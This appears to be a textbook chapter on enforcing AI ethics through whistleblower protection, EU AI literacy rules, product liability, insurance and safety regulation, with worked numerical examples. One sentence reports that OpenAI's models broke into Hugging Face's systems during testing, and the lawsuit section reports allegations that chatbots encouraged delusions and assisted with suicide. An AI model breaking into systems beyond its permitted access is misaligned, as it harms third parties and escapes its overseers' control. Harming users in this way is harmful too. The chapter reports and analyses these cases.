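Suppose 80% of a company's developers notice that its hiring tool ranks older applicants lower. Half of those who notice think the launch should wait, and a quarter of that half tell someone who can stop it, so 10% of all the developers act. A course that made every developer notice the problem would raise that figure to 12.5%, while doubling the share who speak up would raise it to 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how training can teach every developer to notice a problem without getting many more of them to act on it.

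In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) investigated what stops people from acting. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics for technology companies. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because the workers had no formal power and had to win colleagues over one at a time.

The ethics workers knew a good deal about the subject but usually lacked the authority to require changes. Product managers controlled the time and money and had launch deadlines to meet. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changing it would be expensive. One worker rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that the workers relied on to persuade teams; one intern had three bosses in three months.

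Ethics work was also hard to express in the numbers that companies used to reward people, such as revenue and monthly users. The same intern's team had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost the company more than restricting it, and the intern never saw evidence strong enough to show this. When one ethics worker recommended fairness tools, engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer, though the four-fifths rule, whatever its faults, would have provided one.

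People who raised concerns anyway took a personal risk. One worker, whom the researchers call Dave, started a company's AI ethics programme but left after realising that Dave would have to be the whistleblower if a product went wrong. "There were really no protections in place for me," Dave told them. Interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

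The sample is small and may be unusual. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Conditions have also improved in some companies since the interviews. Deng and colleagues report that dedicated jobs in responsible AI have become more common, and that some employees' performance targets now include documentation. But more than 120 of the 161 studies in their review still mention companies giving this work lower priority than other AI development.

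### What whistleblower protection adds

Ali and colleagues call for whistleblower protections, meaning rules that stop an employer from punishing someone who reports wrongdoing. These rules help at the last step, when a person has noticed a problem and judged it serious but fears the consequences of reporting it. They also let employees take a warning elsewhere when managers ignore it. For example, a developer who knows that a company has hidden a bad audit result could tell a regulator, who would otherwise depend on what the company chose to disclose.

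Protection from retaliation does not let a developer stop a launch, so its value depends on whether the person who receives the warning can act. It also depends on what the law counts as wrongdoing. If a law protects only people who report illegal conduct, a developer who reveals that a product violates the company's own principles may get no protection. For example, a low impact ratio does not by itself breach New York City's audit law. A ban on retaliation also cannot easily help someone who misses a promotion because the company rewards launches, since this can happen without any manager intending to punish them.

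### The AI literacy duty in EU law

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act makes some training a legal duty for all providers and deployers of AI. The duty covers their staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI systems on their behalf, such as contractors. It concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This definition includes noticing problems and some of the knowledge needed to judge them, but it does not give staff any authority to act.

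The original article required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". They had to consider what their staff already knew, the context in which staff would use the system, and the people they would use it on. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation meant to make the rules simpler and easier to comply with. Parliament's text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), dates from 16 June. The amendments came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

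Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They must still consider their staff's knowledge and the context, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. An authority could previously ask whether staff knew enough, but now it can mainly ask whether the organisation made a suitable effort to help them learn. One argument for the change is that no employer can guarantee what an employee understands. The new text also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples and the Act's advisory board to recommend common objectives, which may make the duty clearer.

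National market surveillance authorities, not the Commission's AI Office, enforce Article 4, as Burges Salmon's *AI literacy European Commission publishes FAQ* explains. The duty had applied since 2 February 2025, but these authorities were due to start enforcing it only on 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. The stricter wording was removed a week before enforcement was due to begin. Cabral (2025) had already pointed out that the Act set no fine for breaching Article 4 alone, leaving the authorities only non-financial powers.

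The Commission says organisations cannot skip training just because a person checks the system's output. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025) summarises the Commission's view that AI literacy matters more for these reviewers, because they cannot provide genuine oversight of a system they don't understand. A recruiter who approves every shortlist an AI tool produces would therefore need more training than one who never sees the tool. But the Commission does not require employers to measure what their staff know, so an employer could comply without finding out whether its recruiters ever override a bad ranking.

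In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, likewise requires no standard course, certificate or AI officer. But it warns that a lack of AI literacy can amount to a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed, and it advises organisations to record what training they gave and who took part.

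## Legal liability for harm

The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a company may breach its duty of care if it puts an untrained employee in charge of an AI system. A civil court usually won't make the company pay for that breach until somebody is harmed and sues. Liability can therefore enforce a principle such as avoiding harm only if injured people can prove their cases and companies expect that they will.

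### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a clinic offers its patients a medical chatbot, which a software company built on another developer's language model. A patient asks how much of a drug to take, the chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose, and the patient ends up in hospital.

To win a negligence claim against the software company, the patient has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A defendant who skipped a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the resulting loss. Suppose testing the chatbot's dosage answers would have cost 50,000 dollars and removed a 1% chance of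 injuries causing 20 million dollars in losses. P × L is then 200,000 dollars, which is more than the tests would have cost, so the company was negligent by this standard to skip them.

Under strict liability, the patient does not have to prove carelessness. Legal systems usually reserve pure strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Product liability is typically a form of strict liability that also requires the product to be defective. A careful manufacturer still has to pay, but the patient must show that the chatbot was less safe than people can reasonably expect. American courts often decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a safer one was feasible at a reasonable cost, which makes some product cases resemble negligence cases.

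| Rule | What the patient must prove | What the patient need not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Harm, carelessness, causation | A defect in the chatbot |
| Strict liability | Harm, causation | Carelessness or a defect |
| Product liability | Harm, a defect, causation | Carelessness |

The liability rule can also affect how widely a company sells its product. Under negligence, a company that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, however many clinics it supplies. Strict liability makes it pay for those accidents too, so it has a reason to consider whether supplying another clinic is worth the risk. Economists distinguish between levels of care and levels of activity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) illustrates the difference with driving, where care is how cautiously people drive each mile and activity is how many miles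 they drive.

### Why AI makes fault, defects and causation hard to prove

A patient who sues over harm from an AI system can prove the injury with hospital records, but the other elements of the claim are harder to prove. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that liability law assumes fairly stable technology, traceable causes and identifiable human decisions, whereas AI systems are opaque, can change after release and often come from several companies.

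A clinic's chatbot can recommend an overdose without anyone at the software company having decided that it should. The error may have come from the language model's training data, from instructions the software company added, or from the clinic's decision to let the chatbot answer questions about doses. To prove fault, the patient has to find a decision that a careful company would have made differently, but the companies hold the records of those decisions.

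One wrong answer is weak evidence that a chatbot is defective. An exploding kettle is plainly defective, but a chatbot that gets one dosage question in 10,000 wrong might be safer than a tired doctor. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a patient harmed by a wrong answer may be unable to reproduce it, particularly if the developer has since updated the model. Causation may also be disputed, for example if the patient ignored a correct dose printed on the packet.

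In cases about medicines, courts already let claimants use statistics from studies even when nobody knows exactly how a drug caused an injury. A claimant's expert could similarly put thousands of dosage questions to the chatbot and count the errors. But the expert would need access to the version the patient used, which the company may have replaced.

When an AI system has a long supply chain, each defendant can blame someone else for the harm. Tran describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American developer, such as one of Meta's Llama models. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the local company's responsibility may be relatively clear, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer shares it. The claimant may also have to work out which country's courts can hear the case and which law applies. Such questions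 arise even when there is only one victim, as when an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated the mayor in a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead. Tran's analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often these obstacles cause valid claims to fail.

### When the threat of paying changes what companies do

Suppose a precaution costs a company 3 million dollars and prevents an expected 10 million in harm, for a net gain to society of 7 million. The company compares the 3 million with the damages it would otherwise expect to pay, so it takes the precaution only if injured people have more than a 30% chance of recovering their losses. If the chance is 20%, for example, the precaution saves the company only 2 million in expected damages, and the company skips it.

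More generally, the company takes the precaution if p × s × H > C, where p is the probability that injured people receive any compensation, s is the share of their losses that the company pays when they do, H is the expected harm that the precaution prevents, and C is its cost.

| Probability of recovery (p) | Share of losses paid (s) | Expected saving | Does the company spend 3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
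| 0.2 | All | 2 million | No |
| 0.5 | All | 5 million | Yes |
| 0.5 | Half | 2.5 million | No |

This calculation leaves out legal fees and damage to the company's reputation, both of which strengthen the case for the precaution. Courts in some countries can award punitive damages beyond the claimant's loss. If only one injured person in five recovers compensation, a court could in theory restore the company's full incentive to take the precaution by awarding that person five times the loss.

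Logs and disclosure rules work by raising p. Suppose half of the people injured by a chatbot realise what happened and sue, and 40% of those who sue can prove their case, so p is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A log could preserve the chatbot's answer, and a disclosure rule could make the company hand the log over. If this evidence let 80% of claimants win, p would rise to 0.4 and the company would take the precaution. But better evidence cannot help people who never sue. If only a quarter of injured people discovered that AI had harmed them, the precaution would save the company at most 2.5 million, even if every claimant won.

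Limited assets weaken a company's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster costing 1 billion, an expected harm of 10 million. A company with assets of 200 million can lose no more than that, so averting the disaster saves it an expected 2 million. It would skip a precaution costing more than 2 million even if every victim were certain to win in court. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout notes that the prospect of a government bailout can weaken a company's incentives in the same way.

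Settlements can have a similar effect. A claimant with an even chance of winning 1 million might accept 300,000 because a trial could take years and end with nothing. If the company settled every claim at that discount, a precaution that would have saved it 5 million would save only 3 million, which is no more than the precaution costs. But a company that fears publicity may pay more to settle than it would expect to lose in court.

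Companies can also use contracts to shift losses onto their customers. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. If courts enforce such a term, the bank's liability to those customers gives it little reason to prevent the losses.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has made it easier to recover damages for some kinds of harm through the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but a correction moved the start a day earlier, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

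Older products remain under the old rules. However, if an update or an AI system's continued learning substantially modifies a product, the law treats the modified version as entering the market at that time. A chatbot released in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update.

The directive makes clear that software, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet, is a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. Information does not count as a product. This leaves some doubt about the medical chatbot, because a court could see its overdose advice as the output of defective software or as wrong information.

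Manufacturers also remain responsible for more of what happens after release. They cannot escape liability by proving that a defect arose after release if it came from software under their control, such as an update, or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. An AI company would therefore struggle to defend itself by arguing that its model had acted on its own.

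#### Evidence and presumptions

The patient still has to prove harm, a defect and causation, but the directive makes the last two easier to prove. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the software company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form people can understand. Reed Smith reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents.

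The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the claimant has established a defect and the harm is of a kind that such defects typically cause, the court also presumes causation.

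A further presumption applies when proof would be excessively difficult, for example when the company has disclosed everything but the patient cannot tell from thousands of pages about a neural network what went wrong. The court then presumes a defect, causation or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that a claimant does not have to describe an AI system's specific characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

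These rules reduce the legal advantage of keeping poor records. Under ordinary rules of proof, a company with no logs might be safer in court than one whose logs revealed the error. The preamble treats a product that lacks legally required logging as breaking a safety rule, so the court should presume a defect. A company with no legal duty to keep logs does not face this presumption, although a patient who sues it may still benefit from the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult.

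AI companies also keep a potentially important defence. A manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control could not have revealed the defect. A developer might use this defence for a rare failure of a large language model. The standard is demanding because it depends on what anyone could have known, not on what the developer knew. Countries can depart from this rule. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

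#### Who pays, and for what

The directive lets injured people claim from more than one company in a long supply chain. If the underlying language model was defective, the patient can seek full compensation from either the software company or the model's developer, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other. A clinic that puts its own brand on the chatbot can count as a manufacturer too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. None of these companies can use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the patient. The directive allows member states to set up schemes to compensate people when the liable company is bankrupt, but does not require them to.

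The directive covers a narrower range of harm than AI ethics principles do. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not by themselves grounds for a claim, so a rejected job applicant cannot use the directive against a biased hiring tool. As ActuIA points out, the directive makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses.

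#### National laws

Each EU country must pass a law implementing the directive by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government published a draft that month but had not sent a bill to parliament when the law firm Wolf Theiss updated its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*. Bulgaria's government had not submitted its draft to parliament by 27 November. Delay matters because people generally cannot rely directly on an EU directive when they sue a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, they may have to use the older national rules,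 unless the new law applies retroactively, as Bulgaria's draft would.

National laws may also differ in ways that affect AI cases. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could help claimants obtain a presumption. Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows such wording. Courts have not yet started to apply the presumptions, so it is still uncertain how they will work for AI.

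### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The directive would have covered fault-based claims under national law, including some that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. One example the Commission gave was a person who suffers discrimination in a recruitment process that uses AI.

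Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it, in some cases before the injured person had sued. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care.

The proposal also included a presumption that would have made one difficult link in causation easier to prove, while still holding companies liable only if they were at fault. Suppose a rejected applicant showed that a provider had broken a legal duty to check its hiring tool's training data for bias. If this failure was reasonably likely to have influenced the applicant's score, the court could have presumed that it had. The applicant would still have had to prove that the score led to the rejection and that the rejection caused a loss.

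After the withdrawal, people can still bring claims for discrimination or negligence under national laws, but each country's own rules of evidence apply. Tran sees both the revised Product Liability Directive and the failed proposal as recognition that people harmed by AI systems have trouble obtaining evidence.

Members of the European Parliament debated reviving the proposal in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability law that also covered AI development and testing, and argued that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, as the maker of an exploding phone charger would. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules, according to Stanciuc.

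Kokalari's argument addresses the demand for safety rules better than the demand for compensation, because the AI Act does not entitle injured people to damages. Van Sparrentak has identified a real gap in the case of testing, because a company can avoid liability under the Product Liability Directive by proving that it neither placed a product on the market nor put it into service. That defence may cover damage a model does during a test. In any case, Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive after OpenAI's models broke into its systems, because only natural persons can do so. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also links the renewed debate to incidents during testing and to uncertainty about who in the supply chain should pay.

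### American lawsuits over chatbots

In the United States, families have brought some of the most prominent claims against AI companies. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued the company's founders and Google. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the founders had worked at Google before starting the company and that Google later rehired them.

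*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a chatbot is a product under American law. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. The ruling was preliminary, so Garcia would still have had to prove at trial that the design was defective and had caused her son's death. Causation is especially difficult to prove in such cases because defendants can point to other sources of distress.

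The defendants agreed to settle before trial in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, who also settled four other cases, Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. These would be the first resolutions in a wave of lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm among teenagers, according to Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

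The settlements spared the families a trial, but they also meant that no jury decided what makes a chatbot's design defective. Other developers therefore learned less about their legal duties than they could have from a verdict. The lawsuits may still have influenced Character.AI, which announced in October 2025, while Garcia's case was pending, that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Politicians and regulators were also putting pressure on the company.

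Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in California in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They combined product liability claims about ChatGPT's design and warnings with negligence claims, which gave them more than one legal basis for seeking damages.

State governments have also begun to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

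The states have more money and staff than most families, and they can use many users' experiences to show a pattern. Their central allegation concerns what OpenAI told the public. Checking those statements against the company's internal records may be easier than establishing what caused one person's death. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### Which principles liability reaches

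Of the principles most common in AI ethics guidelines, avoiding harm is the one that liability can best enforce. A physical injury has an identifiable victim and a cost that courts are used to estimating. A court can also make the principle of responsibility more specific by deciding which company has to pay.

Privacy and fairness depend more on other laws. In the EU, people can seek compensation for privacy breaches under data protection law, and rejected applicants may have a claim under discrimination law. But ordinary rules of causation work badly for unfairness that shows up only in statistics. In the original hiring example, the tool selected 40% of White applicants but only 28% of the 400 Black applicants. If the two groups were equally qualified and bias explained the whole gap, the tool wrongly rejected 48 Black applicants. It rejected 288 in total, so the chance that any particular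 one of them lost an interview because of bias is 48 / 288, or about 17%.

A court that required each applicant to prove causation on the balance of probabilities could dismiss all 288 claims, even though 48 were justified. Claims based on group results, such as disparate-impact claims, avoid part of this problem because a court can find a selection method unlawful without first identifying the 48 applicants with justified claims. This is one reason the American dispute over disparate impact matters for enforcing fairness.

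Liability is also hard to enforce when many people each lose a small amount. If an AI pricing tool overcharged a million customers by $5 each, the total loss would be $5 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $5. A class action can combine the claims if the law allows one and the customers discover the overcharge.

Liability is least useful when a company's only fault is a lack of transparency, because a developer that refuses to say what data it used may cause no loss that a court can measure. Courts can act if the company misleads people, as the state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of doing, and they can order disclosure once a lawsuit is under way. Administrative fines are a better way to enforce a general duty of transparency, because a regulator can impose them without identifying an injured person.

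### Insurers as private enforcers

An insurer that pays for a company's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect the company's safety practices, charge less for good ones, require specific precautions or refuse cover. It can also make the company pay the first part of each loss. But insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that a company which no longer bears the full cost of an accident has less reason to avoid one. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

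Insurance could help most with companies that have too little money to pay for a disaster. One example is the company with assets of 200 million and a 1% chance of causing 1 billion in harm. If the law required it to insure against the full amount, and victims were certain to recover, the precaution would save the insurer 10 million in expected claims. The insurer could then discount the premium by well over 3 million, which would make the precaution worthwhile for the company. Without a legal requirement, the company has little reason to buy that much cover, because most of the benefit would go to victims it could not otherwise have paid.

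However, an insurer cannot make up for claims that fail. If victims recovered with a probability of only 0.2, the precaution would cost 3 million but save the insurer only 2 million, so the insurer could not profitably offer a discount large enough to cover it. Insurers also have no financial reason to police unfairness or secrecy that their customers never have to pay for.

Insurers have a mixed record of improving safety in other industries. Trout cites some that enforced safety codes, audited companies and paid for safety research. Others underpriced their premiums to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information to avoid liability. Trout finds that insurance has more potential to improve safety where catastrophes harm outsiders than where products injure their own users, since customers can also punish the maker of a dangerous product by leaving.

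Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal mandate for the most advanced AI. A few major developers would have to insure against catastrophic risks with a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then have a stake in the others' safety. The law would bar developers from relying on pure captives, insurers that a single company sets up to cover itself, because these would add little outside scrutiny. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from wider use of AI insurance, but says the company did not fund the research.

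The proposal depends on insurers being able to judge risks they have little experience with. Tran reports that major insurers are piloting policies for financial losses from chatbots' false statements, where it is relatively easy to identify the victims and measure their losses. Insurers can learn from frequent small claims, but a catastrophic AI accident might happen once or never. Insurers could still require sensible precautions without knowing the exact probability of an accident, although they might choose precautions that are easy to check over ones that work. For losses as large as those from a nuclear accident, private insurers often need the state to cover the part they cannot pay. That would protect victims, but developers and insurers would have less reason to prevent the largest disasters if taxpayers bore the cost.

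## How the four mechanisms depend on one another

Insurance can help when a company has too little money to pay for an accident, but it doesn't help victims who never find out who harmed them. Legislators can address this problem with regulation, meaning rules that companies must follow whether or not anyone is hurt. These rules can require review, monitoring or staff training. They also cost money, which is a reason to ask when liability alone would be enough.

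### When one mechanism may be enough

In the working paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) compares liability with safety regulation on four conditions: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely the company is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The paper was published as a journal article in 1984.

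| Condition | Liability does better when | Regulation does better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company understands it better than officials do | Officials understand it better |
| Ability to pay | The company's assets cover the harm | The harm could exceed its assets |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Victims notice the harm and can trace it | The harm is hidden, delayed or spread thinly |
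| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so few cases reach court | A rule that is cheap to check prevents many lawsuits |

Shavell thought governments had broadly chosen well by these standards. They left ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and regulated serious hazards to health and the environment.

The case for relying on liability for AI is mixed. Developers understand their own systems best, which seems to favour it. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that the developers of the most capable models are best placed to invent safety practices, while regulators lack expertise and information. But they also assume that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. They therefore recommend starting with broad legal principles and close oversight, then adding more specific rules later. Tran argues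 that even sophisticated assessments before release cannot reliably predict harms that emerge only in real use. A clinic that buys a medical chatbot knows even less than the developer, but a regulator with incident reports from a hundred clinics could know more than any one of those clinics.

The ability to pay depends on the size of the harm. A large developer can compensate a patient for an overdose, a start-up may not be able to, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Trout adds that even a rich AI company may take too little care, because it may be racing rivals for market share, those rivals can benefit from its safety research without paying for it, and its founders may be overconfident. None of these reasons is among Shavell's four conditions, so a company could meet all four and still be careless.

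AI companies have a good chance of escaping lawsuits over some harms. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports the argument that AI harms resemble threats to public health, because people may not notice or be able to measure them, and that regulation suits them better than lawsuits do. This argument applies much better to a biased hiring tool than to a chatbot that puts a patient in hospital. Even victims who know what happened may not sue if a lawsuit would cost more than the harm. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, describes such a case, in which a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would certainly prevent it. If the harm is $10,000 and a lawsuit costs $15,000, nobody sues, so the company has no reason to spend $100 on preventing it.

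Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise only after somebody is hurt, while inspectors have to visit every company, including the careful ones. For low-risk software such as a spelling checker, waiting for a rare lawsuit is probably cheaper than inspecting every developer.

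Liability alone could be enough for some AI systems. Suppose a warehouse's AI-controlled forklift crushes a customer's goods. The customer can see the damage, price it and identify the forklift's owner, who can afford to pay. The threat of paying gives the owner enough reason to test the forklift and train staff without a regulator's order.

Review alone may be enough for a single irreversible decision. If a hospital's committee refuses to publish patient records for AI research, there is nothing to monitor. If it approves publication and someone later identifies the patients, monitoring cannot make the records private again.

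The hiring tool and the medical chatbot are harder cases. Applicants rarely learn why they were not offered an interview, and both products can change after a committee approves them.

### Why unpredictable courts strengthen the case for regulation

Shavell (1984) found in a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, that combining safety rules with the threat of lawsuits is generally better for society than using either alone. Regulators lack perfect information, so a single standard is too strict for companies whose accidents would be small and too lenient for those whose accidents would be large. Liability can lead the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires, and the standard restrains companies that expect to escape lawsuits.

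That argument depends on some companies escaping lawsuits or being unable to pay. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that liability and regulation can complement each other even if every victim sues and every company can pay, because a company has to choose its precautions before it knows what a court will consider reasonable care.

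In the working paper behind that article, Kolstad and colleagues (1987) write the company's expected cost as C(x) + R(x) × A(x), where x is the level of precaution, C is its cost, A is the expected harm, and R is the probability that a court finds the precaution inadequate. Society would do best if the company minimised C(x) + A(x), because someone bears the harm whether or not the court awards damages.

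Extra precaution benefits a company by reducing both the expected harm and the chance of losing in court. If the court's standard is only slightly uncertain, spending a little more on precautions makes the company much less likely to lose, so it may spend too much. If the standard is very uncertain, the company could win despite being careless or lose despite being careful. Spending more then barely changes its chances, so it may spend too little.

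This example uses invented numbers to show how a safety rule can help. Suppose a software company can spend $1, $2, $3 or $4 million testing a medical chatbot. If courts are fairly predictable, its chance of being found negligent is 100%, 95%, 50% or 5%, respectively. If courts are unpredictable, the chances are 60%, 55%, 50% and 45%. The table gives the costs in millions of dollars, with the lowest total in each column in bold.

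| Spending on tests | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's cost, predictable courts | Company's cost, unpredictable courts | Unpredictable courts and a 2 million minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 7 | Not allowed |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 6.75 | **4.75** | 7 |
| 3 | 3.6 | **6.6** | 4.8 | 4.8 | **6.27** |
| 4 | 2.8 | 6.8 | **4.14** | 5.26 | 6.29 |

Society would prefer the company to spend 3 million. The company spends 4 million if courts are fairly predictable and 2 million if they are not.

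A legal minimum of 2 million corrects the underspending, even though it is below the ideal. The company now knows that a court will expect more than the minimum, so its chance of losing rises to 100% if it spends 2 million, 91% if it spends 3 million and 82% if it spends 4 million. It chooses 3 million. A minimum of 3 million would go too far, because the company would then spend 4 million on tests, expecting to pay 6.52 million rather than the 6.6 million it would expect to pay if it merely complied. This illustrates Kolstad and colleagues' most surprising result, that a safety rule should usually demand less than the best level of precaution when liability also applies.

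The result assumes that courts treat the rule as a minimum and don't accept compliance as proof of reasonable care. Where courts are already predictable, adding a rule can make companies overspend even more. The model also leaves out the cost of running either system. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that the argument needs a further, mild assumption to be complete.

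AI currently fits the model's high-uncertainty case reasonably well. Kolstad and colleagues illustrated that case with genetic engineering, then a new technology whose proper precautions nobody yet knew, and used car accidents as their example of low uncertainty. Courts have decided few cases about chatbots, and the Character.AI cases ended in settlements. As courts decide more cases, this reason for combining liability with safety regulation will weaken. A different reason will remain for AI systems that can kill or seriously injure people. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that combining the two can be best where damages make up for only part of a victim's loss.

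Kolstad and colleagues also suggest using regulation alone where no lawsuit could succeed, for example because the harm is too new for anyone to understand or too small for any one person to notice.

### What a shared flaw does to layered mechanisms

Safety engineers call the use of several protections against the same failure "defence in depth". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to controlling an infectious disease with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth". How much a layer is worth depends on whether it fails independently of the others.

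Suppose a medical chatbot would injure a patient unless one of the four mechanisms prevented it. The probabilities below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Mechanism | Probability that it fails to prevent the harm |
|---|---|
| Ethics review | 0.4 |
| Monitoring | 0.5 |
| Training | 0.8 |
| Liability | 0.6 |

If the mechanisms fail independently, the probability that all four fail is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096, or 9.6%. Review alone would fail to prevent the harm 40% of the time. Even training, the weakest of the four, would help a little by reducing the probability that every mechanism fails from 12% to 9.6%.

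The mechanisms may not be independent, however. Suppose they all rely on the developer's own risk file, which lists the hazards the developer has found and the tests it has run. Reviewers read the file, monitors use it to choose what to measure, trainers take examples from it, and the company's lawyers use it to estimate what the company might have to pay. If the file does not mention that the chatbot confuses milligrams with micrograms, all four may miss the problem.

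Suppose a flaw in the file disables all four mechanisms in 20% of cases, and they fail independently at the original rates in the other 80%. The probability that the harm occurs is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.096 = 0.2768, or about 27.7%, almost three times the 9.6% expected if the mechanisms always failed independently.

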